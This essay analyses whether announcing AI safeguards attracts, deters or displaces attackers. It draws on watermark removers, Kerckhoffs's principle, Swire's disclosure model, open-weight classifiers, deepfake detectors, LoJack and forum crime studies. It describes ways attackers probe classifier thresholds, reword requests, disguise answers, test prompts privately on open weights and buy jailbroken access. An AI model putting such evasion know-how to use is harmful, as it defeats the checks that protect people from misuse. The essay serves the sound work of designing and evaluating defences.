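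In *I made an OSS tool to remove Sora 2 Watermark*, a programmer posting as kuberwastaken offered a free remover made less than 72 hours after Sora 2's release. No Film School's *Sora 2’s Watermark Can Be Removed* reported that removal methods appeared after around five days. Within about a week, half a dozen websites offered to remove the watermark. 404 Media tested three of them and reported in *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* that they worked in seconds.

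Their makers and users had different reasons. Kuberwastaken had noticed people on social media believing Sora videos despite the watermark, and said the tool was meant to push OpenAI into making the mark more obvious. The interviewee who wanted to disprove claims of control had a similar motive. Some users wanted video without the watermark for work. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, one of them threatened to cancel a Pro membership in ten days if the mark stayed.

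OpenAI's announcement may not have caused the watermark removers to appear within three days. The watermark was on every video, so anybody who saw a clip knew about the safeguard without reading OpenAI's post. It also got in the way of ordinary use, which gave people a reason to remove it unrelated to any challenge. And Sora 2 was popular, with a million downloads in a few days. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media that the removers were predictable, because people had released such tools within hours of the launch of earlier models that added visible marks.

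OpenAI probably learned less from these attacks than it would have from jailbreaks, because someone who uploads a finished video to another website leaves no failed attempts in OpenAI's logs. The company could download and study the removers, but it couldn't count their users or see which methods had failed.

### Separating the announcement from the launch

Companies usually announce safeguards on the day they launch a new model, which makes it hard to tell why people rush to attack it. They may be responding to what the company said about its defences, or they may want to play with a new model. Inie and colleagues noted that public reports of failures appeared within hours of each major company's release, which fits either explanation.

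The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 gives an idea of how large the model's own effect can be. Posts on r/ChatGPT rose to about 700 a day that week, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. Dai and colleagues found that the most common topics included hatred of the new version, the removal of an older model and lost conversations. If jailbreak posts had kept their usual share of the total, their number would have risen more than fivefold.

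*Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people with AI companions around the same launch. It used an interrupted time series, a method that extends the trend from before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards. Discussion of model changes jumped and posts sharing creative work dropped. The method can show that posting changed at launch, but it can't separate the effects of two causes that began on the same day.

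Shen and colleagues' data have the same weakness. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI introduced more capable and better defended versions of ChatGPT. The November version apparently contained a safeguard that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. This is slight evidence against the announcement as the cause, because attackers may have written longer prompts after their old ones stopped working. From September onwards, most of the prompts came from websites, and a change in where people posted could also have changed the average length.

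Better evidence would come from days when only one thing changes:

| What happens that day | What a rise in attempts would reflect |
|---|---|
| A new model, with no new claim about safeguards | Interest in the model |
| A new claim about an existing safeguard on an existing model | The announcement |
| A new safeguard on an existing model, with no announcement | People running into more refusals |
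| All of these together | A mixture |

Sora 2 came close to providing such a case because OpenAI added a safeguard against videos that infringe copyright shortly after the launch. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reported that the safeguard was easy to bypass with tricks that already worked on other generators. But nobody has published counts of attempts before and after the change, and a successful test by journalists doesn't show whether users were trying harder. Public challenges also take place apart from launches, but their prizes could also explain any increase in effort.

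A developer could estimate how many attacks an announcement attracts, even from a single launch, if it announced a stronger safeguard for only one topic. Suppose people normally make 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity. A company launches a new model and advertises a better biology safeguard, and the next day there are 5,000 attempts on biology and 4,000 on cybersecurity. The launch alone would account for the rise to 4,000 on each topic, and the announcement for about 1,000 more on biology. Somebody who looked only at biology would attribute all 4,000 extra attempts to the announcement. The comparison fails if the announcement drew people away from cybersecurity, or if the new model had improved much more at biology than at cybersecurity.

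The number of blocked requests can jump on launch day even if nobody is trying harder, because a new classifier may flag requests that the old one ignored. To correct for this, the developer could run the new classifier over stored requests from the weeks before launch and compare how many it flags before and after. It would also help to separate new accounts from old ones and record how often each person tried again after a refusal, since many newcomers making two attempts each are a different problem from a few regulars who keep trying for hours.

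Public posts can't replace these logs, since they mostly record successes by people who want others to see them, but they can help with timing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the day a jailbreak prompt received the most votes on a sharing site as the day it went viral. Researchers could compare those dates with the dates when companies described their safeguards, particularly in weeks when no model came out. Dai and colleagues' analysis can't make this comparison, because it looks for changes in trend only at the dates of twelve major model releases. Any data series that continues past December 2025 also has to allow for Reddit's ban, which would have reduced the number of visible jailbreak posts even if everyone had carried on as before.

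To measure how announcements affect whole jailbreak communities, a company would have to vary their timing, tossing a coin to decide whether to publish each safeguard's description on launch day or a few weeks later. Showing a notice about a safeguard to a random half of a model's users and comparing how often each half tries to break it would be cleaner, but jailbreakers talk to each other, and a single screenshot on Discord could tell the other half about the notice within minutes.

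## What attackers learn from a published design

A developer that publishes nothing about a safeguard still can't count on keeping it secret, because documents leak, employees change jobs and users share what they find. Military cryptographers had the same problem in the 19th century and concluded that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. That principle still shapes arguments about what to publish.

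### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six principles for military ciphers. The one that now bears his name requires that a system not depend on secrecy and cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, also quote the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version: "The enemy knows the system being used." The opposite approach, security by obscurity, relies on attackers not knowing how a defence works.

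Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a cipher that replaces letters with consecutive numbers. The system is the rule for numbering the letters, and the key is the number that stands for A. An enemy who knows the system could try all 26 possible keys in a few minutes. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

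The key is short and independent of the system's design, so users who lose one can choose another. If the design were the secret, a single leak would force them to replace the whole system. Publishing the design also lets outsiders attack it for years before anybody has to trust it. Swire says cryptographers regard surviving such attacks as crucial evidence that a system is secure.

### Looking for the key in a safety classifier

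A safety classifier has several secrets, but none of them protects it the way a cryptographic key protects a message. The most obvious candidate is its weights, the numbers set during training, because a developer can keep them private and change them by retraining. But people break classifiers without seeing the weights, by sending requests and reading the replies, and a jailbreak may still work after retraining.

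Attackers can work out much of the written policy that tells some classifiers what to block by seeing which requests get through. This limits the value of keeping the policy secret, even though it looks more like a key because it is short and easy to edit. An attack that makes the classifier ignore its policy also works regardless of the policy's contents. Anybody can also find roughly where a classifier's blocking threshold lies by making a request slightly more or less suspicious.

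Encryption works because the intended reader has a key that an intruder doesn't. A classifier has no key to check, so it has to tell a cook asking about mustard from someone asking about mustard gas by what they write. Access limits are closer to encryption because a verified customer can have a password that a stranger lacks, but the password doesn't show what the customer plans to do with the answer.

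Swire adds that if mathematicians found a fast way to break the standard encryption system of the time, hiding how messages were encrypted would become more useful again, because no fundamentally strong design would be available. AI safeguards arguably already lack such a design, since the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The success of open designs in cryptography is therefore only weak evidence that developers should publish the full designs of their classifiers.

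### Swire's matrix

Security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles them by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Treating each answer as high or low gives four cases, which he calls paradigms. The last column of this table applies them to AI safeguards:

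| Paradigm | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A repair that other developers can copy |
| Military | High | Low | The rule for choosing which accounts to monitor |
| Information sharing | High | High | A working jailbreak with no fix yet |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that a chatbot refuses some requests |

The choice is easy in the open source and military cases. With information sharing, it depends on which side gains more, and how soon.

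Swire's argument for openness is strongest when many separate people have to install a fix. A company can't tell millions of users how to repair an e-mail program without attackers finding out too. Secrecy works better in a military setting, where commanders know who is on their side and can order them to change a defence. A company running its own chatbot is more like an army than a software publisher, because it can repair a classifier for every user overnight without explaining anything. But other AI companies may have the same weakness, and they can't repair it until somebody tells them about it.

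People who accept the matrix can still disagree about where a disclosure belongs in it. In November 2025, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox argued against publishing prompt injections, pieces of text that trick an AI system into disregarding its instructions. According to Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, she reasoned that no patch exists and that blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves almost endless variations. On this view, publication helps defenders little and gives attackers a starting point. Miessler, who works in security, disagrees on both points. He says serious attackers already know how to automate the search for prompts, and that defenders can learn enough to stop perhaps 50 to 90% of attacks.

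Either could be right about a particular prompt. A developer could test Cox's half of the argument by training a classifier on published attacks and measuring how many new variants it blocks. It is harder to find out what attackers already knew. Shostack makes the same point about software in *Swire on Disclosure*, a comment on a draft of Swire's paper. He compares public information with an underground market and notes that outsiders can't easily judge how well that market works.

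### Pits and cameras

Swire starts explaining why secrets fail with the example of a pit covered in leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but others see the fall and walk round it. How well hiding works depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they learn. Swire treats all three as measures of how closely an attack resembles a first attempt.

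He illustrates this with a program that has twelve routes in, eleven of which permanently freeze the intruder's copy. An intruder with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of getting in. An intruder with plenty of copies can try the routes in turn and will find the open one after 6.5 attempts on average. If 100 intruders share what they learn, they need only about 106 attempts in total for each of them to get in once.

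Swire's remedy is to keep moving the pits. If the program's designer could choose a new open route at random after every attempt, the same 100 intruders would need about 1,200 attempts, because nothing they told each other would help. Updating a classifier every day is an attempt to do this, but blocking one exact wording changes the defence only slightly.

Safeguards on a public chatbot are hard to keep hidden, because asking questions takes little effort, a refusal shows the attacker that an attempt has failed, and jailbreak communities share what works. FAR.AI's kit broke Grok 4.5 so cheaply that a complete description of that model's safeguards could have saved an attacker very little. For a model that takes an expert seven hours to break, an equally complete description might save most of a working day.

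The developer has one advantage over Swire's software designer. In 2004, Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected that attackers can run any program as often as they like. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) records Swire's reply that they may not be able to when the program runs on somebody else's computer. A chatbot runs on its developer's computers. If the developer suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests and makes it hard to open new ones, each attempt becomes more like a first attempt, and secrecy lasts longer.

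Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can go unnoticed by somebody who walks past it many times. Monitoring can work the same way if the developer examines conversations afterwards and the chatbot's replies don't change, because the attacker then has no failed attempt to learn from. Swire favours secrecy for surveillance, and in a reply to Shostack he called it the one clear case for secrecy.

Even a secret safeguard reveals something when the defender acts on what it detects. An attacker who loses an account seconds after sending a prompt can guess what caused it. Suspending a group of accounts a week later would reveal much less, but it would also give their users another week to do harm. Shostack warns that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that underestimating it leads to bad decisions. For example, a developer might rely on a secret rule for months after attackers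 have worked it out.

Secrecy also makes a safeguard harder for outsiders to check. Swire expects companies with little competition to hide more than is good for society, so some suspicion is reasonable when a developer redacts a safety report. He says openness about government surveillance may be justified even where it doesn't improve security. The same could be true of openness about a chatbot that monitors conversations or, like Fable 5, limits its answers without telling the user. One compromise is to tell users about the monitoring and its purpose but keep the rules that trigger a review private.

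### The case for transparency in AI

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it gives the owner a false sense of security and tends to weaken designs over time. They draw three lessons for AI from the history of computer security.

A developer can say exactly what a system does not protect against. Security engineers write threat models, which list the attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers put more work into describing what their systems guarantee than what they leave uncovered. A hospital could use a list of what a safeguard leaves uncovered to decide where it needs its own checks. An attacker could use the same list to choose a topic, so its value depends on how quickly customers or the developer can cover the gaps.

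The "many eyes" argument is that the more people look at a system, the sooner they will find its faults. The US standards agency NIST requires a full public description of every encryption method entered in its competitions, and researchers attack the candidates before anyone adopts one widely. Hall and colleagues cite a caveat from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who says openness improves security only if people actually study the code and developers fix it promptly. AI companies often fail to meet the first condition because their terms of service forbid the necessary tests. A company that publishes its design but bans testing may lose the help of well-meaning researchers while attackers continue to study it.

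The third lesson is that public trust in an encryption system or an AI model depends on information from its developer. Most people can't judge these systems themselves, and many can't avoid depending on them, so they rely on experts, regulators and public testing, all of which need that information. This gives the developer a good reason to share it with someone outside the company, but doesn't always require publishing it.

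The history of anonymised data shows both the benefit and the drawback of learning in public. Companies and governments used to release records without names, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. From around 2000, researchers identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Organisations became more cautious, and other researchers developed mathematical ways to measure privacy. Hall and colleagues count this as progress, although nobody could take back the data already released, just as nobody can take back the weights of an open-weight model.

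Hall and colleagues also identify places where the comparison with security research doesn't fit AI. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, so fully explaining the model could expose other people's information. Publishing the measure that a system optimises can also encourage people to game it, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful because its workings are public. A classifier's score is one example. An attacker who sees that a new wording lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.7 knows which direction to try next, even though both versions were blocked.

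Another limit is that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks, who raises this possibility mainly because weaknesses in AI are hard to fix. Similarly, biologists can't patch everyone's immune system after somebody publishes a dangerous method. Hall and colleagues also write about openness in AI generally, and say that securing AI systems isn't their focus. Their evidence supports outside scrutiny more strongly than it supports publishing every detail of a safeguard.

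### OpenAI's open-weight classifiers

In late October 2025, OpenAI went further than publishing a description and released two safety classifiers for anyone to download. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) explains that companies previously had to collect examples and retrain a classifier whenever they changed their rules. The new classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, take a written policy as input and apply it, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy.

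David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, said the release would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Somebody with the weights can use software to test hundreds of thousands of prompts on a private computer. Attacks that researchers develop this way on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, so the release could also affect companies that never use OpenAI's classifiers. The study of stand-in models by Fenaux and colleagues is consistent with this.

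John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected that if the whole industry adopted standards developed by OpenAI, it would entrench one company's view of what counts as safe. A shared classifier also gives attackers more to gain from breaking it. Swire similarly observed that breaking one copy of a popular program may show how to break them all. Separate policies reduce this risk only for attacks that depend on the wording of the policy.

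Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute defended sharing defences. He accepted that it may cause "short-term pain" but expected it to produce much stronger defences in the long run. He also thought OpenAI probably saw little risk to its main models, which have other safeguards and teams who test them continually. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also defended sharing, saying that determined jailbreakers would succeed anyway. His group had found by accident a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He thought free classifiers were still useful against people who try less hard.

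Krueger and Mavroudis could both be right, because one describes how quickly attackers benefit and the other describes how strong the defences eventually become. If Trager is right, the release is closer to Swire's open source case, since attackers who would have succeeded anyway gain little from it. But the argument gets weaker as safeguards improve. If an expert would need weeks to break a closed classifier, publishing its weights could save most of that time.

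Private practice also removes the main benefit a defender gets from attacks. When somebody tries 100,000 prompts on a chatbot, the developer can record them, learn from them and close the account. But the developer may see only the prompt that finally works if the attacker tries the rest on their own computer. Researchers can run the same tests and report what they find, and the long-term gain that Mavroudis expects depends on enough of them doing so. Nobody in the dispute gave figures for attackers or researchers, so his forecast is hard to check.

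### The blinking detector

One inventor of a method for detecting early deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate real people, described what happened after he published it. The method, presented in *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018), detected fake videos from how the faces blinked. Li, Chang and Lyu posted the paper on 7 June 2018, and their university publicised it two weeks later.

The detector exploited a gap in the photographs used to train deepfake programs. People seldom publish pictures of themselves with their eyes shut, so the programs had few examples of closed eyes to learn from. Lyu's *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye* gives a healthy adult's blinking rate as once every 2 to 10 seconds. The detector found the face and eyes in each frame, and a neural network classified the eyes as open or closed. A face that blinked far too seldom was probably fake.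 Lyu reported a detection rate of over 95%.

In his article, Lyu announced the detector and described how it worked, how well it had tested and where it would fail. He explained that forgers could produce normal blinking by adding pictures of closed eyes, or video, to their training data, which anyone who understood the method could have worked out. In August 2018, Lyu said his team had a more effective technique but would keep it private for a while to preserve a small advantage over forgers, according to Naked Security's *DARPA takes aim at deepfake forgeries*. In a comment on that report, a reader complained that forgers were learning from the publicity what to improve.

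About a year after his paper came out, Lyu wrote in *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had adapted. He was more explicit about the cause in Verizon's *Media Forensics*, an interview, saying that people quickly develop ways to counter a published detector. The faces in fake videos had begun to blink more normally after his paper was published.

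The order of events fits that explanation, but forgers already had a reason to fix the blinking, because a face that never blinks can look strange to human viewers too. Deepfakes can also gain lifelike details that nobody tried to add. Some later detectors looked for the slight changes in skin colour caused by a heartbeat. When Peter Eisert and his colleagues tested one on recent deepfakes, it often found a realistic pulse. Eisert told BBC Science Focus that the pulse can carry over from the real video used to drive the fake. Publication may therefore have shortened the blinking detector's useful life without being the only reason it stopped working.

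Defenders also gained from publication. *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*, which Lyu wrote for Scientific American in 2020, describes a surge of interest in detection after the early work. By then, some forgers were also adding invisible noise to their videos to mislead detectors. A secret detector might have worked for longer, but it could have helped only people Lyu's team trusted with it.

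### Cues that are cheap or costly to fake

Blinking was easy to fake because a forger only had to add some suitable pictures. Lyu's group later found a harder test, based on the reflections in the eyes of computer-generated portraits. A person's eyes see the same scene and should reflect nearly the same lights, but in many generated faces the reflections didn't match. Lyu explained in Forcepoint's podcast *It's All in the (Deepfake) Experience* that copying one eye's reflection onto the other wouldn't fool the detector, because real reflections differ by a small shift that it can calculate. Developers of the image generators needed much more data to get the reflections right, but they had largely done so by the next generation of models.

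A cue that is harder to fake can stay useful for longer after publication, but it may still disappear as the technology improves. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, says new videos no longer have the distortions around the eyes and jaw that used to reveal fakes. He now puts more hope in measures such as cryptographic signatures attached to genuine media. Signing relies on a secret key, which the blinking detector lacked, so everybody can know how it works while only the key's owner can sign. A signature can show where a video came from, but an unsigned video may still be genuine and a signed one may still mislead.

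The designers of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, wanted a test that would remain hard after they had published its code. Safety classifiers similarly need to remain hard to evade after developers publish their design. An attacker can change the wording of a request in seconds, and tests by Shen and colleagues showed how well this can work. If a developer published a list of suspicious phrases, attackers could avoid them.

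Attackers can disguise a question more easily than its answer. Someone who wants working instructions for a weapon needs an answer that contains them in usable form, and instructions watered down enough to pass a classifier may no longer be useful. Announcing that a second classifier checks the finished answer therefore gives away less than announcing which words it flags. This check can also fail, because some attackers get the model to disguise its answer, but the disguise has to get past the classifier and be simple enough for the model to write without ruining the instructions.

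## When an announcement deters attackers or sends them elsewhere

Some people who read that a safeguard is strong won't attack it because they expect to succeed too rarely. Others may hold back because they are afraid of getting caught. In the earlier dollar example, an attempt earned $10 more than it cost on average, so a 1% chance of losing something worth $1,000, such as a business account, would cancel the average profit.

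An announcement can also make other targets look easier, so that attackers switch to competitors' models. Criminologists call this displacement. For example, attempts on the developer's model might fall from 1,000 a day to 600 while attempts on other models rise by 300. The developer would see a 40% drop, but the total across all models would fall by only 100 attempts a day. The displacement rate would be 300 out of 400, or 75%.

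Car theft is a good place to look for real figures, because one anti-theft device went on sale in two very different ways.

### A tracker in an unknown car

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car that police can switch on remotely and track if the car is stolen. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that 95% of stolen cars with LoJack were recovered, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had LoJack, so thieves could know the system existed without knowing which cars to avoid.

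In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) tested whether LoJack also protected other people's cars. LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and 12 markets by the end of 1994, so they could compare places and years with and without it. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, the data cover 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and include local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

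Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks installed in central cities prevented one car theft a year. Other crimes didn't change appreciably, so there was little sign that thieves switched to burglary or robbery. LoJack buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit. Car theft in Boston fell by half after LoJack arrived, but this is weaker evidence than the estimate because crime was changing quickly in those years for many reasons.

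Only about 2% of cars in a city had LoJack after five years, but that can still worry a professional, who deals with many cars. The slides give the example of a chop shop, a business that dismantles stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one tracked car (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). At 100 cars, the chance is 95%. One tracker can lead the police to the whole business, and NBER reports that LoJack helped break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

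Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, sets out the thief's decision as a formula. Stealing a car is worthwhile if

B(1 − P) − J · P ≥ C

where B is what the chop shop pays, P is the chance of getting caught, J is the cost of going to jail and C is the cost of carrying out the theft. To put invented numbers on it, let B be $1,000 and J be $10,000, and let P be 5% for an ordinary car and 90% for one with LoJack. An ordinary car is then worth $450 to the thief before the cost of stealing it. If 2% of cars have a hidden LoJack, the average chance of getting caught rises to 6.7%, and the value of stealing any car falls to $263. Stickers on the protected cars would undo this. Thieves would leave those cars alone and still expect $450 from each of the others.

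Ayres later reconsidered whom LoJack deterred. In *freakonomics of car theft* (2007), he describes going out with police who traced a stolen car to the owner's cousin. The owner had arranged the theft to claim the insurance. He had bought the car used and didn't know it had LoJack. Some of the thefts LoJack prevented may therefore have been frauds by owners.

### When thieves know which cars to avoid

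In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack for free in certain new models, starting in one state in 2001 and adding three more in 2002. Its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, examined insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 and found that the protected cars' risk of theft fell by 48%.

That meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, a displacement rate of 18%. He found no clear evidence of a shift to other models, perhaps because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car. This well-publicised safeguard therefore still reduced total thefts by about 97 a year. His 2008 draft had concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states, so the estimate seems sensitive to the data and method.

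Displacement can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Anyone who used the unprotected states as a comparison group would add the rise of 22 thefts there to the fall of 119 and credit LoJack with preventing 141 thefts. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this by comparing each group of cars with its own past. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing attacks on a newly announced safeguard with attacks on a competitor's model.

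AI companies usually say which model they have protected, as Ford did and LoJack in the United States did not. Displacement could easily exceed 18%, because switching to another chatbot takes less effort than stealing a car in another state. But an attacker who needs the most capable model may have no good substitute, like a thief who needs parts for a particular Ford model.

A company could get closer to the American version by announcing that it reviews some accounts without revealing which. If several companies did this together, an attacker would gain less by switching between them.

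### Warning attackers about a trap

Car thieves can walk away, so a drop in thefts doesn't show how a warning affects someone who goes ahead anyway. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, tested this by paying professional red-teamers to break into simulated company networks. Some networks contained decoys, fake computers that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. Some participants were warned that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

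Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of the 139 participants. Each had a full day and a separate copy of the network, with 50 real computers and, in half of the conditions, 50 decoys as well. These are the averages per person for two measures of progress:

| Condition | People | Successful break-ins reported | Alerts from one well-known attack on real computers |
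|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys slowed people down, and on the second measure they worked much better when people were warned about them. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although a few people blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist, and one complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes". A false warning may work better on a real network, where more things go wrong for ordinary reasons and could make an attacker suspicious.

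Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned touched their first one after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who hadn't, so the warning didn't make people more cautious at first. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. In an earlier pilot, telling people specifically to expect decoys had slowed their first moves, so a warning may need to be precise to make people careful rather than curious.

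The evidence on effort is more limited. People facing decoys made about 17% fewer keystrokes, but keystrokes are a crude measure of effort, and the paper reports no similar effect from the warning. It also leaves out comparisons that weren't statistically significant, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance. More importantly, the participants had been hired to attack this network for a day. They risked no punishment and couldn't switch to an easier network, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have made them give up or go elsewhere.

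For a chatbot, a decoy would be a plausible but useless answer to a dangerous question. If a developer announced that it sometimes gives such answers, an attacker would have to check every apparent success. Fable 5's deliberately weakened answers were partly like this. The drawback, as the objections to them show, is that honest users also have to doubt the answers they get.

### Promising to check at random

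Researchers use models called security games to study defenders who can't guard everything. The defender chooses how often to guard each target, and attackers learn those odds but not where the guards will be on a given day. Publishing the odds can help the defender.

In an invented example, a developer can afford to have staff review some of its accounts. An attack earns $100 if nobody reviews the account and costs the attacker $400 if somebody does. With a share r of accounts under review, the expected gain is

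100(1 − r) − 400r = 100 − 500r

which is negative once r exceeds 20%. Reviewing a random 21% of accounts would therefore be enough to deter anybody who does this sum. If the developer kept the rate secret, attackers might guess that it was 10% and go ahead.

A binding promise also helps keep attackers from coming back. Once the attacks stop, the developer will be tempted to save money by cutting the reviews, and attackers who expect this will return. The developer removes the temptation by committing to a review rate that an outside auditor can check.

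AI developers may not be able to meet the conditions that make this work:

- The punishment has to hurt. If a banned user loses only a $20 subscription and can open another account, the developer has to review more than 83% of accounts.
- Reviewers have to recognise an attack when they see one. If they miss half of them, the original 20% becomes 40%.
- Attackers have to believe the published rate and care about the cost. Somebody planning a mass killing may not be weighing up $400.
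- Trying again has to be risky. A classifier that checked a random 80% of requests, with no penalty for those it caught, would let a persistent attacker through after five attempts on average.

The example also assumes that the attacker has no other model to attack. If they can carry out a worse but risk-free attack worth $50 on another model, they will switch to it as soon as the review rate passes 10%, and no higher rate will make them stop altogether.

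### What criminals on forums do

For many criminals, the alternative to a safeguarded model is an open-weight model running on their own computer. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, provides the best evidence on whether they use one. The researchers collected 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the collection to July 2026. Many of the threads have little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

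Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "Dark AI", meaning chatbots supposedly built or altered for crime. Interest in these had been falling since early that year, while people talked more about jailbreaking mainstream models. Jailbreaking then became harder, and forum members complained that jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, on which old jailbreaks keep working.

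This looks like displacement, but Hughes and colleagues describe the offline models the criminals moved to as much weaker, slower and demanding to run. They conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back beginners and large-scale misuse, although they also say safeguards can't deter motivated attackers.

The benefit from this kind of displacement will shrink if open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that they already perform comparably on cybersecurity tasks, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). This seems to conflict with the complaints on the forums, though a model can do well in a researcher's test and still be of little use to a beginner with an old laptop.

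Much criminal use of AI doesn't need a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found people using chatbots for ordinary programming, writing filler text for websites and administering scams. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members took up Claude for general coding, much as legitimate programmers did. An announcement about stronger safeguards against dangerous requests gives these people no reason to leave, because most of what they ask for looks harmless.

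The forums are open to anyone, so studying them reveals more about beginners and small-time fraudsters than about organised gangs or government hackers. People who have found something that works may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful method would normally lead someone to sell tools or tutorials, and they saw little of that. But some of this trade may have moved to Discord and Telegram.

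### Paying somebody else for access

Criminals who can't jailbreak a model themselves can pay for a service that claims to do it. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 212 such services that found only eight systems behind them. In 2024, people claiming to run one well-known criminal chatbot announced that they were closing it and admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of what anyone could get elsewhere.

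More recent services seem similar. Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one and found that it ran on an open model from Mistral, with instructions to pretend to be an AI without limits. It mostly repeated public cybersecurity articles, and advertised features such as automatic scanning didn't exist. Only about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users, roughly 5%, had paid. Kommersant gives prices of $60 to $700 for disguised general-purpose models, while CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gives $20 to $50 for an ordinary subscription.

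One leaked customer list can't represent the whole market, and other sellers do offer something that works. The service that Todd described as reselling jailbroken access to Grok had a public page that people could find through Google, with five price levels. The choice of Grok fits the idea that attackers go where safeguards are weak, given how cheaply FAR.AI's kit broke Grok 4.5. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found another subscription on a hacking forum. The service could write malicious software, and its selling point was that buyers wouldn't have to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude. A seller would have little reason to advertise this if those models were easy to jailbreak.

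Security companies often describe a much bigger trade. Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. Both accounts could be true, because the number of advertisements can rise quickly while few people buy. In 2026, forum members also noticed more sellers charging for access to Claude that they didn't have.

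Prices might be a better guide than advertisements to how hard safeguards are to break. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for sexualised images of real people made with jailbroken or poorly protected models. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a picture or $75 for 90. If prices rose after a developer strengthened its safeguards, that would suggest the images had become harder to make, much as the price of CAPTCHA solving reflects the cost of getting past that test. The comparison would have to exclude sellers who deliver nothing.

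### What developers' threat reports can show

AI companies also publish reports about criminals they have caught using their models. Hughes and colleagues discuss one from Anthropic about cyber-espionage groups that used a coding assistant to run common hacking tools on a larger scale. The researchers also cite a rebuttal that suggests many of these attempts failed. Such reports can cover skilled attackers who never post on open forums, but outsiders generally can't examine the data behind them.

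These reports can confirm that some serious attackers weren't deterred, but they are much less useful for counting those who were. An attacker who gives up after reading an announcement and one who downloads an open-weight model both disappear from the company's logs. If the company improves its detection at the same time, it may ban more accounts even though fewer people are attacking.

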